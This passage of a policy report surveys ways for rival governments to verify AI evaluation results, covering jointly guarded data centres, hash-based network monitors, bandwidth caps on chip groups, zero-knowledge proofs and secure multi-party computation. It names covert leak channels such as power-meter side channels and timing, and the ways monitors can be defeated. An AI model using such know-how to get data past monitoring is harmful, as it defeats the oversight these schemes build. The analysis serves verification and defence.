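2. The checker then chooses some of the questions at random.
3. The trusted data centre receives the weights and the chosen questions, confirms that they match the hashes and runs them again.
4. It releases only a statement of whether the answers agree.

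If the developer had falsified 50 answers in a test of 1,000 questions, adding five percentage points to its score, a checker who repeated 60 of the questions would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If it had falsified only ten, the checker would have to repeat about 260 for the same chance. As with tests on several vendors' chips, the two sides would have to allow for small differences in arithmetic.

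This procedure verifies the score but reveals the questions to the developer in the first step. If the questions are secret, the whole test has to run in the trusted data centre.

Trust in that building would come from dividing control of it between the two states. Baker and colleagues describe a layout in which the checking state supplies and operates the computers, while the inspected state controls the space around them. The inspected state blocks radio signals, perhaps with a metal enclosure, supervises the operators, searches people as they leave and limits how much information goes out. A hidden function in a chip could then read the weights but would have no easy way to send them anywhere. To check the results, the checking state could repeat the test on hardware from a supplier it trusts. It could also emulate a suspect chip in software, though one expert told Baker and colleagues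 that this costs about 10,000 times as much as running the chip.

Harack and colleagues would put the building in a neutral country, where nothing could enter or leave without both sides' consent. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device if the other attacked. The host country could still seize the site or threaten to shut it, so they suggest several sites in different countries.

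Sealing the building completely is difficult because the cameras and sensors that reassure each government must send signals out. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that even a power meter can reveal data despite confidential computing, if it measures a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second. They propose that people who examine secrets inside send out only a single bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from a distance.

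Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". It might need new AI hardware or extremely strict security. The developer would also bring in weights and code that its government might by then guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. They say most of the methods they survey need years of research first, and list trusted data centres among the projects that must start early. Harack and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about timing and think construction could begin immediately. But they know of no public, robust solution to the security problems, and of no civilian AI data centre that experts believe could withstand a serious attack by a capable state.

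Both studies are about policing AI work across whole countries, which could involve millions of chips. A site for testing models would need far fewer chips, perhaps one or a few racks of GPUs. Two governments could probably build such a site sooner than a countrywide system, but its machines would need equally strong protection.

### Monitoring from outside the chip

Rival states could also put their own equipment around the AI chips instead of modifying the chips themselves. Harack and colleagues estimate that simple devices of this kind might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's machines.

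| Method | What both sides must be able to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Meters for power, heat and similar signals | Simple sensors | Too imprecise to reveal small amounts of secret work |
| Taps on the data centre's outside connections | Cables, splitters and the search for hidden links | Do not show what happens inside |
| A supervising processor beside each AI chip | The processor and its tamper-proof box | One compromised processor may defeat the check; unknown effect on speed |
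| A jointly guarded data centre | The building, the guards and the limits on what leaves | No proven security against a capable state |

Cankaya and colleagues designed a network monitor that needs no processor trusted by both sides. It computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves the data centre and sends the checker only the hashes. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any computing, let the operator watch the line to the checker and confirm that it carries nothing else. The checker can later pick any hash, and the operator must produce the matching data at a secure facility.

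An operator might try to smuggle information out in the timing of its messages or in technical fields whose values it can choose. The device evens out the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together, so neither can predict or choose them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 were misreported, 3,200 random checks would detect this with 96 per cent confidence, however much traffic there was.

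The monitor is still a design, and its inventors expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It depends on guards and inspections to rule out any hidden connection, and it would not stop an operator from running secret work whose results never left the building. It could help to show that a reported score came from a recorded run, but could not prevent the data centre's owner from reading the questions in a machine's memory.

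Limiting the speed of outside connections is simpler. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. The slow links would be enough for answering text questions but not for joining a large training run. They would also protect model weights better than test questions. At one million bits per second, copying out a model of one trillion bytes would take about 93 days, while copying out a test of 1,000 questions, at about 4 million bits, would take four seconds.

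Simple devices can still be insecure. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained. But two governments can examine, copy and replace a small device much more easily than an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a supervising processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, whereas building equivalent security into the AI chip itself might take three to five.

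### Cryptography in place of a trusted chip

Two cryptographic methods could, in principle, remove the need to trust the chip vendor. One is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the developer show that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the weights. The checker can verify the proof on any computer it trusts, so a forged attestation would be useless. But the developer must see the evaluator's questions to compute the answers, so the proof protects the weights and the integrity of the score but can't keep the questions secret.

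In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged these proofs impractical at scale and doubted that they could answer every question that might arise under a treaty. They cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions would take about ten days on one machine. Leading models are much larger, and proofs take longer for larger models. Proving has probably become faster since then, and more machines could share the work, so time alone may not rule out a short test of a modest model.

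Secure multi-party computation can protect the questions as well. The developer splits its weights and the evaluator splits its questions among several machines, so that no machine holds either in readable form. In 2023 a system called PUMA took about five minutes per token, roughly a short word, with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about three and a half days. With 200-token answers, it would take nearly two years.

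PUMA divides the work among three parties and assumes that no two of them collude and that all of them follow the procedure. The United States and China would therefore need a third party that would not collude with either. Stricter methods can detect a party that cheats, but they require more computation. Each government would also have to trust its own computer and the vendor of its chip, though it could choose the chip and guard the machine.

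The slowness matters less for evaluation than for commercial use, because a government might accept a wait of several days for an important result. Two rival states could already design a test within these limits, using a few hundred secret multiple-choice questions and a small model. For the largest models and long written answers, a guarded building is more practical, though nobody has yet shown that one would withstand a determined state.
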